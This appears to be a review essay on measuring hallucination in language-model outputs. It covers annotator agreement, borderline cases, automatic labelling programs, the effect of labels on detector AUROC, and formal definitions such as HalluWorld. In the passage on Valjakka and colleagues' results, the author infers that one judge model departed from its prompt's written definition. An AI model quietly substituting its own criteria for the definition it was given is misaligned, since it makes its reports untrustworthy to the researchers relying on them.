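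Their written rules settle several cases on which people might otherwise disagree. Equivalent dates in the Islamic and Gregorian calendars both count as correct. An answer with the right conclusion but false supporting evidence counts as hallucinated. For example, a model correctly named the chapter of the Qur'an that has two verses calling for prostration, but gave the second verse as 29 instead of 77. That makes the whole answer hallucinated, though the annotators marked only "29" as the error.

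Two features of the study make agreement easier. First, the experts who wrote the questions revised or removed any that had several defensible answers, which took out many of the cases people would dispute. Second, the kappa measures agreement between each expert's labels and those of two research assistants who checked the finished records. The assistants could see the expert's label, so they had to overrule a specialist to disagree.

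Annotators in *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) saw an original text beside an edited version and decided whether the edit had introduced a hallucination. Their average kappa was 0.83. Only the edited words could be at fault, so the annotators knew where to look. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) also reports a high kappa, 0.81, for labellers who began from a reference answer.

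### Why the figures differ

Agreement was lower in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023), in which three annotators marked hallucinations in free text. They looked for the smallest spans that would have to change to make a response faithful to its source. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two annotators, ranged from 0.39 to 0.55, even though the researchers had revised the guidelines after a pilot with 17 annotators. These figures only measure whether annotators agreed that a response contained some hallucination, so two annotators who marked different words in the same response count as agreeing.

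| Study | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alansari and colleagues | Judge an answer against a verified answer | Kappa 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Bekhouche and colleagues | Check an expert's labels: hallucinated or not; broad type; fine type | Kappa 0.92; 0.86; 0.80 |
| *Halluverse-M^3* | Compare an original with an edited text | Kappa 0.83 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Mark spans in restaurant descriptions; dialogue; news summaries | Fleiss' kappa 0.55; 0.50; 0.39 |
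| Bao and colleagues | Find the worst fault in a difficult summary: two classes; three classes | Alpha 0.679; 0.58 |

The most important difference is probably how much the labeller has to search and interpret. Someone has already researched and decided the correct answer when the task is a short question with a verified answer. With a summary, the labeller must compare every phrase with a long passage and decide how much the passage implies. CH-Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since agreement was highest for restaurant descriptions, where the source is a short list of attributes, and lowest for news articles. The comparison is rough, because kappa also depends on how common hallucinations are, and they occurred in 54% of the restaurant descriptions but 28% of the news summaries.

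In the figures from Bekhouche and colleagues, agreement falls when more labels are used, but the number of labels can't explain the whole gap between studies. Their labellers agreed better on 22 types than the *FaithBench* annotators did on two classes. Discussion can't explain the gap either, because Bekhouche and colleagues calculated kappa before the experts settled disputed cases, whereas the *FaithBench* annotators apparently still disagreed after talking.

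Agreement also depends on the type of judgement. Rawte and colleagues, whose named types include "generated golem" and "virtual voice", measured agreement separately for each layer of their scheme. For their two sets of prompts, alpha was 0.85 and 0.93 for the named type, but only 0.73 and 0.55 for severity (mild, moderate or alarming). They attribute the difference to subjective assessment. Inconsistent instructions probably also lowered agreement on severity, since the main definition refers to impact and relevance, while the annotation guide refers to how much of the sentence is delusional. The high figures for named types suggest that people can agree on categories with blurred boundaries, at least when most examples fall well inside them. However, those figures come from three graduate students who labelled a tenth of the data, while crowd workers labelled the full collection.

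People can also agree about long free text if they spend enough time on it. Thomson (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, reports high agreement for a method of fact-checking computer-written basketball reports, but each annotator needed 20 to 30 minutes for a 300-word text. The method comes from Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*. Of the 18 crowd workers who attempted their qualifying test, ten made no effort and four failed. Three passed and did the main task. They found 418 errors in 21 reports and failed to reach a majority on how to annotate the error in only 21 cases. That count somewhat overstates their agreement, because Thomson and Reiter had first merged spans that differed slightly and overruled annotators who broke the guidelines.

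### Reiter's borderline cases

Annotators can disagree even when they work carefully and have all the information they need. Reiter's *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* gives several examples to argue that a yes-or-no label is too simple for real use. In one, from the basketball reports, annotators disagreed about the sentence "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage". Some took "frontcourt" to mean the centre, the power forward and the small forward, while others counted only the first two. Suppose the team scored 100 points, with 22 from the centre, 20 from the power forward and 14 from the small forward. If "most of the damage" means more than half the points, the sentence is true for the first group (56 points) and false for the second (42), although both have read the score sheet correctly.

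Thomson and Reiter tried adding a glossary, but annotators who thought they already knew a word did not always look it up. A program would apply the glossary every time. A programmer could define "frontcourt" as three positions and "most of the damage" as more than half the points. This would make the label repeatable, but a reader who uses the narrower meaning would still form a false belief about the game.

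Subjective descriptions are harder to cover with a definition. Reiter asks whether calling a tourist attraction "close" is a hallucination when it is 10 km away. The answer may depend on whether the traveller has a car. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, faced the same problem with short promotional summaries of hotels. They decided that praise such as "a local gem" is not an error, even if the hotel's description does not support it. This rule is sensible for advertising, but someone still has to decide which words are praise, and that is difficult for a word like "close", which is partly praise and partly a claim about distance.

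Their study also shows how easily careless annotation can be mistaken for disagreement. When they paid crowd workers to mark errors in the summaries, only 24% passed the attention checks. One of the project's checks described a hotel in Dubai as having views across the Hudson River. Company experts then examined a sample of the marked spans and found that slightly over half contained no error. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked whatever they could not quickly find in a long description.

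A third case involves a statement that is literally true but misleading. One report says that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and continues, "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". Thomas did score 15, but for the opposing team, the Suns. Most readers will assume that he played for the Grizzlies. A program that checks each claim separately would approve "Isaiah Thomas scored 15 points", because the false suggestion comes only from the sentence before it. Thomson and Reiter call this a context error, and their annotators found 19 in the 21 reports.

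Reiter would count any statement that leads the reader to believe something false as a hallucination, even if it is literally true. This definition captures the harm better than a literal test does, and the Thomas example strongly supports it. But it makes the label depend on what the reader infers. A Suns supporter, for instance, would not be misled by the Thomas example, so a programmer would have to specify a reader.

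People who agree that a sentence is wrong may still disagree about where the error is. Suppose a report says that Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points. Changing the team to the 76ers makes it true, and so does changing the player to Josh Richardson. Thomson and Reiter tell annotators to choose the correction that needs the fewest changes, but here both need one, so the rule determines the number of errors but not their location. A program that checks for errors word by word would have to pick one of the two corrections arbitrarily.

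### Recording the share of annotators

*SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) records annotators' disagreements in the data for SHROOM, a competition in detecting hallucinations. The data contain 4,000 outputs from systems that translate, paraphrase or define words. Five annotators saw each output with a reference text and answered the question "Does the following AI output only contain information supported by the Reference?" The share who answered "no" became the output's probability of hallucination, and the majority answer became its official label.

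Annotators split three to two on 29% to 32% of the outputs, whereas most votes would be nearly unanimous if hallucination were clear-cut. In one example, the dispute is over whether "cigarette" implies tobacco or covers anything smoked in that form. Mickus and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a matter of degree, though they acknowledge that five votes per output are few.

The shares are indeed imprecise. Suppose that 80% of all potential annotators would call a particular output a hallucination. If $p$ is that proportion, the chance that exactly $k$ out of five will do so is

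$$P(k) = \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

With $p = 0.8$, five annotators will split three to two, in either direction, about 26% of the time. About 6% of the time, the majority will say that the output is not a hallucination. So some of SHROOM's divided votes probably concern outputs on which a larger group would mostly agree.

The share estimates how many people from a certain population, given a certain question and reference, would object to the output. It is not the probability that the output is false, and a share of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of the text is hallucinated. It also combines different reasons for objecting. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates them with a simple model:

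$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

Here $\mu_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $i$ believes is right for item $j$, $\mu_j$ is the value common to all annotators, and $\delta_{ij}$ is that annotator's departure from it. Measurement error is added when people do not reliably report what they believe. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) draws a similar line between annotation errors, such as misread instructions, and real ambiguity, which researchers have found even in judgements about whether one text follows from another. A single label from each person is not enough to tell the two apart, because a slip and a considered objection are recorded in the same way.

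Mickus and colleagues have some evidence that the annotators' votes in SHROOM reflect considered objections. They reviewed 200 answers from ten annotators, including the five fastest, and could reconstruct a reasonable justification for every one. Schmidtová and colleagues also recorded the share of people who objected, using 19 to 22 people per hotel summary, and treated disagreement as information. But many of the error spans in their other exercise turned out to be baseless, so the objections to the hotel summaries may well include a higher proportion of plain mistakes than those in SHROOM.

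Divided votes also limit how well any detector can score. The best systems matched SHROOM's majority labels on 85% of outputs in the track without access to the model that produced them, and on 81% in the track with access. A system that labelled every clear case correctly and guessed at random on the 30% that divided the annotators would score 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Mickus and colleagues note that the top results are consistent with this, though it does not prove that the systems were guessing. On a closely divided output, five other annotators might well have produced the opposite official label. For this reason the organisers also compared each system's probabilities with the vote shares, which rewards intermediate probabilities where annotators are divided.

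Later work measures agreement on parts of a text. SHROOM's successor in 2025 asked systems to locate hallucinated spans in 14 languages. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which covers models that describe images, records the share of annotators who marked each span as hallucinated, such as 0.33 or 0.67. Its annotators agreed more on the type of hallucination when they all agreed that there was one, so part of the disagreement about types comes from disagreement about whether anything is wrong.

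### Perceived and actual reliability

In all of these studies, labellers had something to check the output against. The System Hallucination Scale instead measures how reliable people think a system is, which may differ from how reliable it is. In the study by Müller and colleagues, participants wrote their own prompts, including at least three on subjects they knew and at least three traps, such as a request to describe the career of an invented chemist.

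In 44% of the evaluations, participants agreed that the chatbot had presented false information in a confident and misleading way, and in 23% they agreed that it had frequently produced false information. Nobody checked the chatbots' answers, so neither figure is an error rate. Users were bothered more often by how the chatbots presented false information than by how much of it they produced.

The scale can also show whether a person's own ratings are consistent. For each pair of statements, Müller and colleagues calculate

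$$c = \frac{p + n}{4}$$

where $p$ and $n$ are again the ratings of the favourable and unfavourable statements. If the statements are opposites, a consistent user's ratings cancel out and $c$ is near zero. For logical coherence, 74% of pairs fell within 0.25 of zero, but for deceptive presentation only 61% did. Müller and colleagues take this as a sign that users find deceptiveness especially hard to judge. Another explanation is that the two statements are not really opposites. One is that false information was easy to recognise, and the other is that the chatbot presented it confidently and misleadingly. A participant who invents a chemist and then reads a confident account of his career can reasonably agree with both.

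Müller and colleagues propose to test whether perceived reliability follows actual reliability by having experts check the claims in at least 200 conversations that users have also rated. They predict a correlation of at least 0.4 between the ratings and the share of correct claims. If the correlation is below 0.2, they write, the scale does not measure what its name implies and should be renamed or restructured.

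## What automatic labels measure

Researchers who test hallucination detectors need labels for thousands of answers, more than most of them can pay people to read. They usually start with questions that have short reference answers. A language model answers the questions, and a labelling program compares each answer with the reference and marks it as hallucinated or not. The detector scores each answer without using the reference, for example by measuring how uncertain the model was, and the researchers check how well these scores predict the labels.

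These labelling programs are a good test of the last premise in the argument about taxonomies, that any substitute a program can compute picks out different outputs than people would. If the programs' labels do differ from the ones people would give, a detector can score well against those labels by predicting something other than hallucination.

### How four kinds of program label an answer

The simplest programs compare words. ROUGE-L, a score that researchers first used to assess summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, whether or not the words are adjacent. Suppose that sequence has $\ell$ words, the answer has $|a|$ and the reference has $|r|$. *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) gives the formulas for precision, $\ell/|a|$, and recall, $\ell/|r|$. Labelling programs usually combine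 the two into an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\ell}{|a| + |r|}$$

The program marks the answer as hallucinated if the score falls below a threshold, such as 0.3.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of mislabelled answers. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answers "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813". The answer has twelve words and shares one with the reference, so the score is 2/13, or about 0.15, and the program marks a correct answer as hallucinated. Asked how many episodes season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* has, the model answers "23 episodes", while the reference is "24 episodes". These also share one word, but each has only two, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5, and the program accepts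 the wrong answer.

The first error is more common, according to Janiak and colleagues. This is because the formula lowers an answer's score for each extra word. If the reference is a single word and the answer contains it, the score is 2/(n + 1) for an answer of n words. With a threshold of 0.3, the program will mark every such answer of more than five words as hallucinated, even if it is accurate.

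Other programs compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent the meaning of a word in its context. BERTScore matches each token in the answer with the most similar token in the reference and averages the similarities. It then does the same for each token in the reference and combines the two averages as ROUGE-L does. This gives some credit for synonyms. Janiak and colleagues mention a question about topographic maps where the reference is "relief" and the model answers "elevation", which scores zero on ROUGE-L. But similar meaning is a poor guide to truth, since "23" and "24" occur in much the same contexts and probably have similar embeddings. Extra words can also lower the score, because they have no good match in a short reference. When Janiak and colleagues compared both scores with labels from a language model, BERTScore agreed with the labels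 less than ROUGE-L did.

An entailment model performs natural language inference, the task van Deemter's analysis depends on. It takes the reference as a premise and the answer as a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis follows. The labelling program marks the answer as hallucinated if that probability is below a threshold, such as 0.5. This rule should flag "23 episodes". But the reference "1813" does not imply that Jane Austen wrote anything, so a strict entailment model should also reject the full sentence about *Pride and Prejudice*.

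Finally, a language model can act as a judge. The program puts the question, the reference, the answer and some instructions into a prompt, and the judge generates a label. Janiak and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse", and they counted refusals as hallucinations. In one of their tests, a model declined to answer 692 of 3,610 questions. Their prompt also includes a few labelled examples. In one, a correct answer that adds a true detail about the Marvel films is labelled "correct", but none shows a correct answer with a false detail added, so the label in such cases depends on the judge model.

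### Thresholds for the same label

Studies that use ROUGE-L set very different thresholds for counting an answer as correct. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) and *Semantic Density* (2024) require a score above 0.3. *Word-Sequence Entropy* (2024) requires more than 0.5 on either ROUGE-L or a measure of sentence similarity. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) reports results at 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, and *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2023) at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the reference answer is "1813", the answer "It appeared in 1813" scores 0.4, so it is correct at a threshold of 0.3 and wrong at all the others.

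*Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* reports a check on 600 hand-labelled answers, 200 from each of three question collections, that partly overlapped with the reference. On the trivia questions, an overlap threshold of 0.3 caught only 12% of the wrong answers, while 0.7 caught 99%. Correct answers made up 13% of those flagged at 0.7 on the trivia questions and 24% on another collection. The paper favours high thresholds because it is concerned with safety-critical uses, where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. That is sensible, but a laboratory with different priorities could just as reasonably choose 0.3, and the two would then report different hallucination rates for the same answers.

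Some evidence suggests that this doesn't matter for testing detectors. *Semantic Uncertainty* reports that on trivia questions, changing the rule for correctness altered the model's accuracy considerably but hardly affected the detectors' scores. The method in *Semantic Density* beat its rivals at every threshold from 0.1 to 1.0, and *FUSE* (2026) reports a similar result for models that answer questions about images. However, changing only the threshold is a weak test, because ROUGE-L penalises extra words at every threshold. Changing the type of label is more informative. *Shaking to Reveal* (2025) first uses scores from the language model DeepSeek-V3, then repeats the evaluation with ROUGE-L and with BLEURT, another automatic measure of similarity to a reference.

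### How the label changes a detector's score

Researchers usually measure a detector's quality by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, define this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. If $g$ is the detector's score and $h$ is 1 for a hallucinated answer, then

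$$\text{AUROC} = P(g_i < g_j \mid h_i = 0,\ h_j = 1)$$

The AUROC is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect detector. Because the labelling program produces $h$, the AUROC depends on that program as well as on the detector.

Janiak and colleagues measured the size of this effect. They had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer about 11,600 questions from three collections. They scored the same detectors on the same answers twice, once with ROUGE-L labels at a threshold of 0.3 and once with labels from their GPT-4o-mini judge. The models' measured accuracy differed greatly between the two sets of labels. On NQ-Open, a collection of real Google queries, 7.8% of Mistral's answers were correct according to ROUGE-L and 39.0% according to the judge.

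The table shows the AUROC of four detectors in two of the tests. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Semantic entropy measures how widely the model's sampled answers vary in meaning, and Eigenscore measures how much its internal states vary between samples. The last detector measures only the length of the answer.

| Detector | Mistral on NQ-Open: ROUGE-L labels | Mistral on NQ-Open: judge labels | Llama on TriviaQA: ROUGE-L labels | Llama on TriviaQA: judge labels |
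|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.769 | 0.832 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.752 | 0.734 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.760 | 0.691 |

With ROUGE-L labels, answer length was the best of the nine detectors that Janiak and colleagues tried on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. Because of the formula for the F1 score, long answers get low scores and are labeled "hallucinated", so a program that measures length predicts the label very well. With the judge's labels, length was a much weaker detector, though still better than chance because incorrect answers tended to be longer.

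The 45.9% drop that Janiak and colleagues highlight in their abstract is for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. They calculated it relative to the lower score. Relative to the original 0.852, the drop is 31%, but because guessing scores 0.5, perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. On Llama's answers, three of their six main detectors did better on average with the judge's labels than with ROUGE-L's, so their conclusion that performance falls steeply for every method is too strong.

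In another experiment, they duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers. This adds no information or errors, yet four repetitions raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

Santilli and colleagues explain when errors in the labels are harmful. Errors unrelated to a detector's scores add noise and may pull every detector's measured performance towards 0.5, but they don't systematically favour any detector. If the errors and the scores share a cause, such as answer length, some detectors will look better than they are. Several detectors use the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks with every added token. These detectors therefore rate a long, correct answer as uncertain, and ROUGE-L labels it as hallucinated. This agreement raises the detector's measured performance, even though it results from the answer's length and not from its truth.

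Their experiments support this explanation. They tested eight detectors against labels from seven programs, and the ranking of the detectors changed with the program. Detectors that measured only length were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when the labels came from language-model judges.

Word overlap works better when the answers are short. Janiak and colleagues repeated their test after showing the models five sample questions with very short answers. ROUGE-L and the judge gave Llama almost the same accuracy on NQ-Open (28.1% and 29.2%), though they could still have disagreed about individual answers. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) defends ROUGE-L on similar grounds, reporting that it works much like keyword marking in a short-answer exam, and recommends other methods for long texts. Short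 answers may also be why *Semantic Uncertainty* found so little effect on trivia questions.

Santilli and colleagues and Janiak and colleagues both recommend language-model judges. Janiak and colleagues checked 200 answers and found that agreement with human annotators was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. They selected the answers to bring out conflicts between the two labels, so the gap would probably be smaller on a random sample. Santilli and colleagues studied 450 answers with four annotators each and also found that judges agreed best with people. But they warn against using the same language model in both the detector and the judge, because the two could then share errors.

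### Two definitions behind one label

A judge can still apply the wrong definition. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues tested this in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They argue that many labelling programs measure faithfulness to the reference answer when the researchers want to measure factual correctness. They write the two definitions as formulas. In an equivalent notation, let $C(a)$ be the set of claims in the answer $a$, and $R$ the reference answers. For each claim $c$, let $S(c,R)$ be 1 if the reference supports it, $K(c,R)$ be 1 if the reference contradicts it, $V(c)$ be 1 if it is specific enough to verify, and $T(c)$ be 1 if it is true. Otherwise each of these is 0. The formulas are then:

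$$h_{\text{faith}}(a,R) = \max_{c \in C(a)} \bigl(1 - S(c,R)\bigr)$$

$$h_{\text{fact}}(a,R) = \max_{c \in C(a)} \max\bigl\{K(c,R),\ V(c)\,(1 - T(c))\bigr\}$$

The first formula gives 1, meaning "hallucinated", if the answer contains at least one claim that the reference does not support. The second gives 1 if at least one claim contradicts the reference or gets a specific fact wrong, such as a date or name. An answer with no claims gets 0 under both.

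Valjakka and colleagues distinguish four cases. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference answer is "Paris".

| Case | Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer alone | "Paris" | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | "Lyon" | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer with a false detail | "Paris, founded in 1887" | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer with a true detail | "Paris, which lies on the Seine" | 1 | 0 |

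In the table, the formulas give different labels only when a correct answer adds a true detail missing from the reference. They can also differ in other cases. "Paris, a city of great charm" makes a claim that the reference does not support, but the claim is too vague to verify, so the labels are again 1 and 0. If the reference wrongly said "Lyon", the answer "Lyon" would instead be faithful but factually wrong. The answer "Paris" would then count as hallucinated under both formulas, because the formula for factual correctness treats any contradiction of the reference as an error.

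To find out which definition the programs follow in practice, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) answered every question, which gave 900 answers. One annotator labelled all of them for factual correctness, consulting Wikipedia or the web when the reference was not enough. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them, and Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.808.

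Valjakka and colleagues then compared the first annotator's labels with those of ROUGE-L, BERTScore, an entailment model and seven language-model judges. One prompt for the judges defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and barred them from using outside knowledge. Another instructed them to assess factual correctness and not to count true details missing from the reference as hallucinations. The table gives the kappa between some of these programs and the annotator.

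| Labelling program | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, tuned threshold | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| BERTScore, tuned threshold | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Entailment model, threshold 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4, factual-correctness prompt | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
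| Claude Opus 4.7, factual-correctness prompt | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

ROUGE-L did this well only because Valjakka and colleagues tuned its threshold to the human labels. The best thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, about a tenth of those in published studies. At 0.03, one matching word can be enough for a 65-word answer to count as correct. Even with tuning, most of ROUGE-L's errors were hallucinated answers labeled correct.

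The entailment model almost always erred in the other direction. It flagged 155 of Llama's answers that the annotator had accepted and missed only one that the annotator had rejected. Its kappa is close to zero because it flagged nearly everything, which is expected when a program applies the faithfulness formula to references of a few words.

GPT-5.4 behaved similarly under the faithfulness prompt. It flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, while the annotator had flagged 153. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 163 of the same answers with the same prompt. Valjakka and colleagues don't identify the reason, but GPT-5.4 probably took the written definition more literally. If so, Claude's kappa was higher because it departed from the instructions in a way that happened to match the annotator's labels. The higher kappa doesn't mean that Claude is better at measuring faithfulness, especially since nobody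 labelled these answers for faithfulness by hand. Despite its kappa of 0.02, GPT-5.4 may have labelled fairly accurately for a different property from the one the annotator labelled.

Further tests with GPT-5-mini show that the disagreement came mainly from the definition in the prompt. The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, so Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short version of it and a structured version of the faithfulness prompt. Over all 900 answers, kappa was 0.41 with the short faithfulness prompt and 0.71 with the short factual-correctness prompt. With the structured prompts, it was 0.31 and 0.74. Switching between the two short prompts changed 30% of the labels. The main addition in the factual-correctness definition was the sentence "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true."

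They also tested the effect of added detail directly. They took 140 answers that both annotators had accepted and had another language model delete everything except the core of each answer, without rewriting. For example, one answer was that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne, "which is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria". The reference was just "Melbourne", so the model deleted the part about Victoria. Two extractions failed a human check, which left 138. GPT-5-mini, using the faithfulness prompt, wrongly flagged 52.9% of the original answers but only 23.2% of the shortened ones. Added detail therefore accounts for more than half of these false positives, but the judge still wrongly flagged 32 shortened answers.

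### Careless specification or resistance to code

One could object that these results show only that researchers were careless. They wanted to measure factual correctness but wrote a definition of faithfulness, and the labels followed that definition. After Valjakka and colleagues corrected the definition, GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of 0.78 on Llama's answers, close to the 0.81 between the two people.

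The objection is largely right about these experiments, and it weakens the premise that any computable substitute picks out different outputs than people do. The premise is strictly true, since no program matched the annotator on every answer. But a second person didn't either, and for short factual answers the best automatic judges differ from one person only slightly more than another person does. The other programs' low scores can't show that hallucination is hard to define in code, because one sentence in a prompt removes most of the gap.

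However, a better prompt did not help every judge. All seven applied the factual-correctness rules properly to six simple test cases, but Llama-3-8B often misapplied them to real answers. With the factual-correctness prompt, it missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinated answers, and its kappa on Mistral's answers fell from 0.28 to 0.22. Even a correct definition can therefore produce wrong labels if the program applies it unreliably, and passing a few easy cases is poor evidence of reliability.

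The best judges also did worse on longer answers. With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Longer answers contain more claims, and a judge that overlooks a single false one mislabels the whole answer. These results are weak evidence of how well judges would label a full report, since 96 tokens is only a short paragraph. GPT-5-mini's kappa also fell from 0.80 on complete answers to 0.53 on answers that had hit a length limit and stopped mid-sentence. The second annotator's kappa fell less, from 0.83 to 0.75.

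The human standard has weaknesses too. All the kappas for the programs measure agreement with one annotator, and a second annotator disagreed with the first on 29 of the 300 answers they both labelled. Valjakka and colleagues did not have the two settle their differences, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be the annotator's. Agreement between the two annotators was lowest on TruthfulQA, at 0.69. They also didn't record how often the annotators had to look beyond the reference. They did report agreement between annotators, though, which 27 of the 64 human evaluations of hallucination reviewed by Schmidtová and colleagues did not.

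Deciding what is true is the hardest part to put into code. To apply the formula for factual correctness, a program would have to split an answer into claims, pick out the verifiable ones and tell which are true. Valjakka and colleagues did not write programs for any of these steps. They describe the division into claims as an idealisation, and they count a claim as true if the annotators judged it correct under the annotation rules. The annotators could look things up, but the judge's prompt contains only the question, the reference and the answer, so the judge has to rely on what it learned in training to decide whether Paris was founded in 1887.

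The faithfulness formula is closer to an operational definition because its only inputs are the answer and the reference, and a critic can inspect both. The better prompt brings the labels closer to what researchers want by letting the judge use knowledge that nobody has written down. If a laboratory replaces the judge, or the provider updates it, the standard of truth may change even if the prompt doesn't.

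## Definitions that fix the standard of truth in advance

A laboratory can keep its standard of truth from changing with the judge by writing it down before the model produces any output. The definition by Liu and colleagues requires this for summaries, answers to questions and the actions of software agents. This approach works very well for chess, where a complete record of the truth exists, but much less well for many of the questions people ask chatbots.

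### The parts of the definition

The definition has five parts:

- The reference world, $W$, fixes what is true. It consists of the possible states of the world, the possible histories of the interaction (instructions, earlier messages, logs) and rules about which states and histories can go together. It can be a document, a database or a running program.
- The view function, $V$, picks out the part of that world that the model can see.
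- The conflict policy, $P$, determines which source wins when two sources disagree.
- The extracted claims, $C(y)$, are the separate statements that the output $y$ makes.
- The truth function, $T_{W,P}(x,c)$, labels each claim $c$, made in response to the input $x$, as true, false or unknown.

An output hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false:

$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

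The view function does not appear in this formula, so it does not change the label. It does help explain an error, since a model that was never given the relevant document has a different problem from one that misread it.

Unknown claims do not count as hallucinations, so how the designer separates "unknown" from "false" affects which claims do. In one example, an article reports that a company's revenue missed expectations and that its chief executive blamed supply problems. A model's summary adds that she praised the company's strong performance. Liu and colleagues label this claim false because it contradicts her explanation of the shortfall, but an executive can blame suppliers and praise the company in the same speech. The label is easier to defend using a rule of their reference world that the article describes the events completely. Database engineers call this a closed-world assumption,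 which treats anything missing from the record as false.

The same rule would make "2016" in the Goldsmith summary a hallucination, even though the year is correct. Without the rule, the year would be unknown and the summary would pass. So whoever writes the rules of the reference world, rather than the definition, determines whether an output must contradict its source to count as a hallucination or need only go beyond it.

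### A button, a chessboard and a Nobel Prize

In another example, a user tells an agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The page has two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent tries to click a button with the identifier "submit-btn", which does not exist. The reference world is the page's code, and the conflict policy is that the code overrides the user's instruction. A program can search the code for the identifier, find nothing and return "false" every time. If the agent had read the page correctly but clicked "Cancel", Liu and colleagues would call that a planning error, not a hallucination.

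They also extract a second claim, that a Submit button is available, and label it false too, but this case is less clear-cut. In HTML, the language of web pages, a button inside a form submits the form unless its code gives it another function, and the code in the example does not. "Confirm Payment" is therefore technically a submit button, even though it isn't labeled "Submit". A person has to choose which meaning to use before a program can apply it.

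Chess leaves less room for such choices because its rules define most of the terms. The state is the position on the board, and the history is the list of moves so far. Suppose a model generates the claim that White can capture Black's queen in one move, but a pawn is in the way. A program can list White's legal moves and find that none captures the queen. The designer can also show the model the board alone or the board with the earlier moves, without changing the right answer. But a model's explanation of its move may include the claim that White has a promising attack, and the rules do not define "promising".

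Vague claims like this are common in answers to open-domain questions. In the Nobel Prize example, the official list of winners lets a program reject the claim that Murakami won. But Liu and colleagues extract another claim from the same answer, that he writes novels exploring alienation and surrealism, and label it true. No official list records the themes of novels. Liu and colleagues describe the reference world for this question as the relevant facts from authoritative sources, such as Nobel announcements and news archives. A program cannot load that description, even though a person can understand it.

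A person labeling claims can also easily change the reference world without noticing. For example, Freedonia is a fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. A document in front of the model states that Freedonia has no real capital, but the model answers that its capital is Freedstadt and that two million people live there. Liu and colleagues label the capital false and the population unknown, reasoning that nobody knows the population in the fictional world. They judged the capital by the real world and the population by the film. By the real world, both claims would be false, because a fictional country has no population either.

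### HalluWorld

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition in a benchmark of about 1,700 questions in three settings: gridworlds, chess and a Linux terminal. The gridworlds are simple game-like rooms with doors, objects, fires and floods. The chess positions are made by playing 14 random legal moves from real puzzles, so that models cannot rely on remembered games. In the terminal tasks, a model reads a long record of commands that another model ran on a Linux computer and answers questions about the files and processes.

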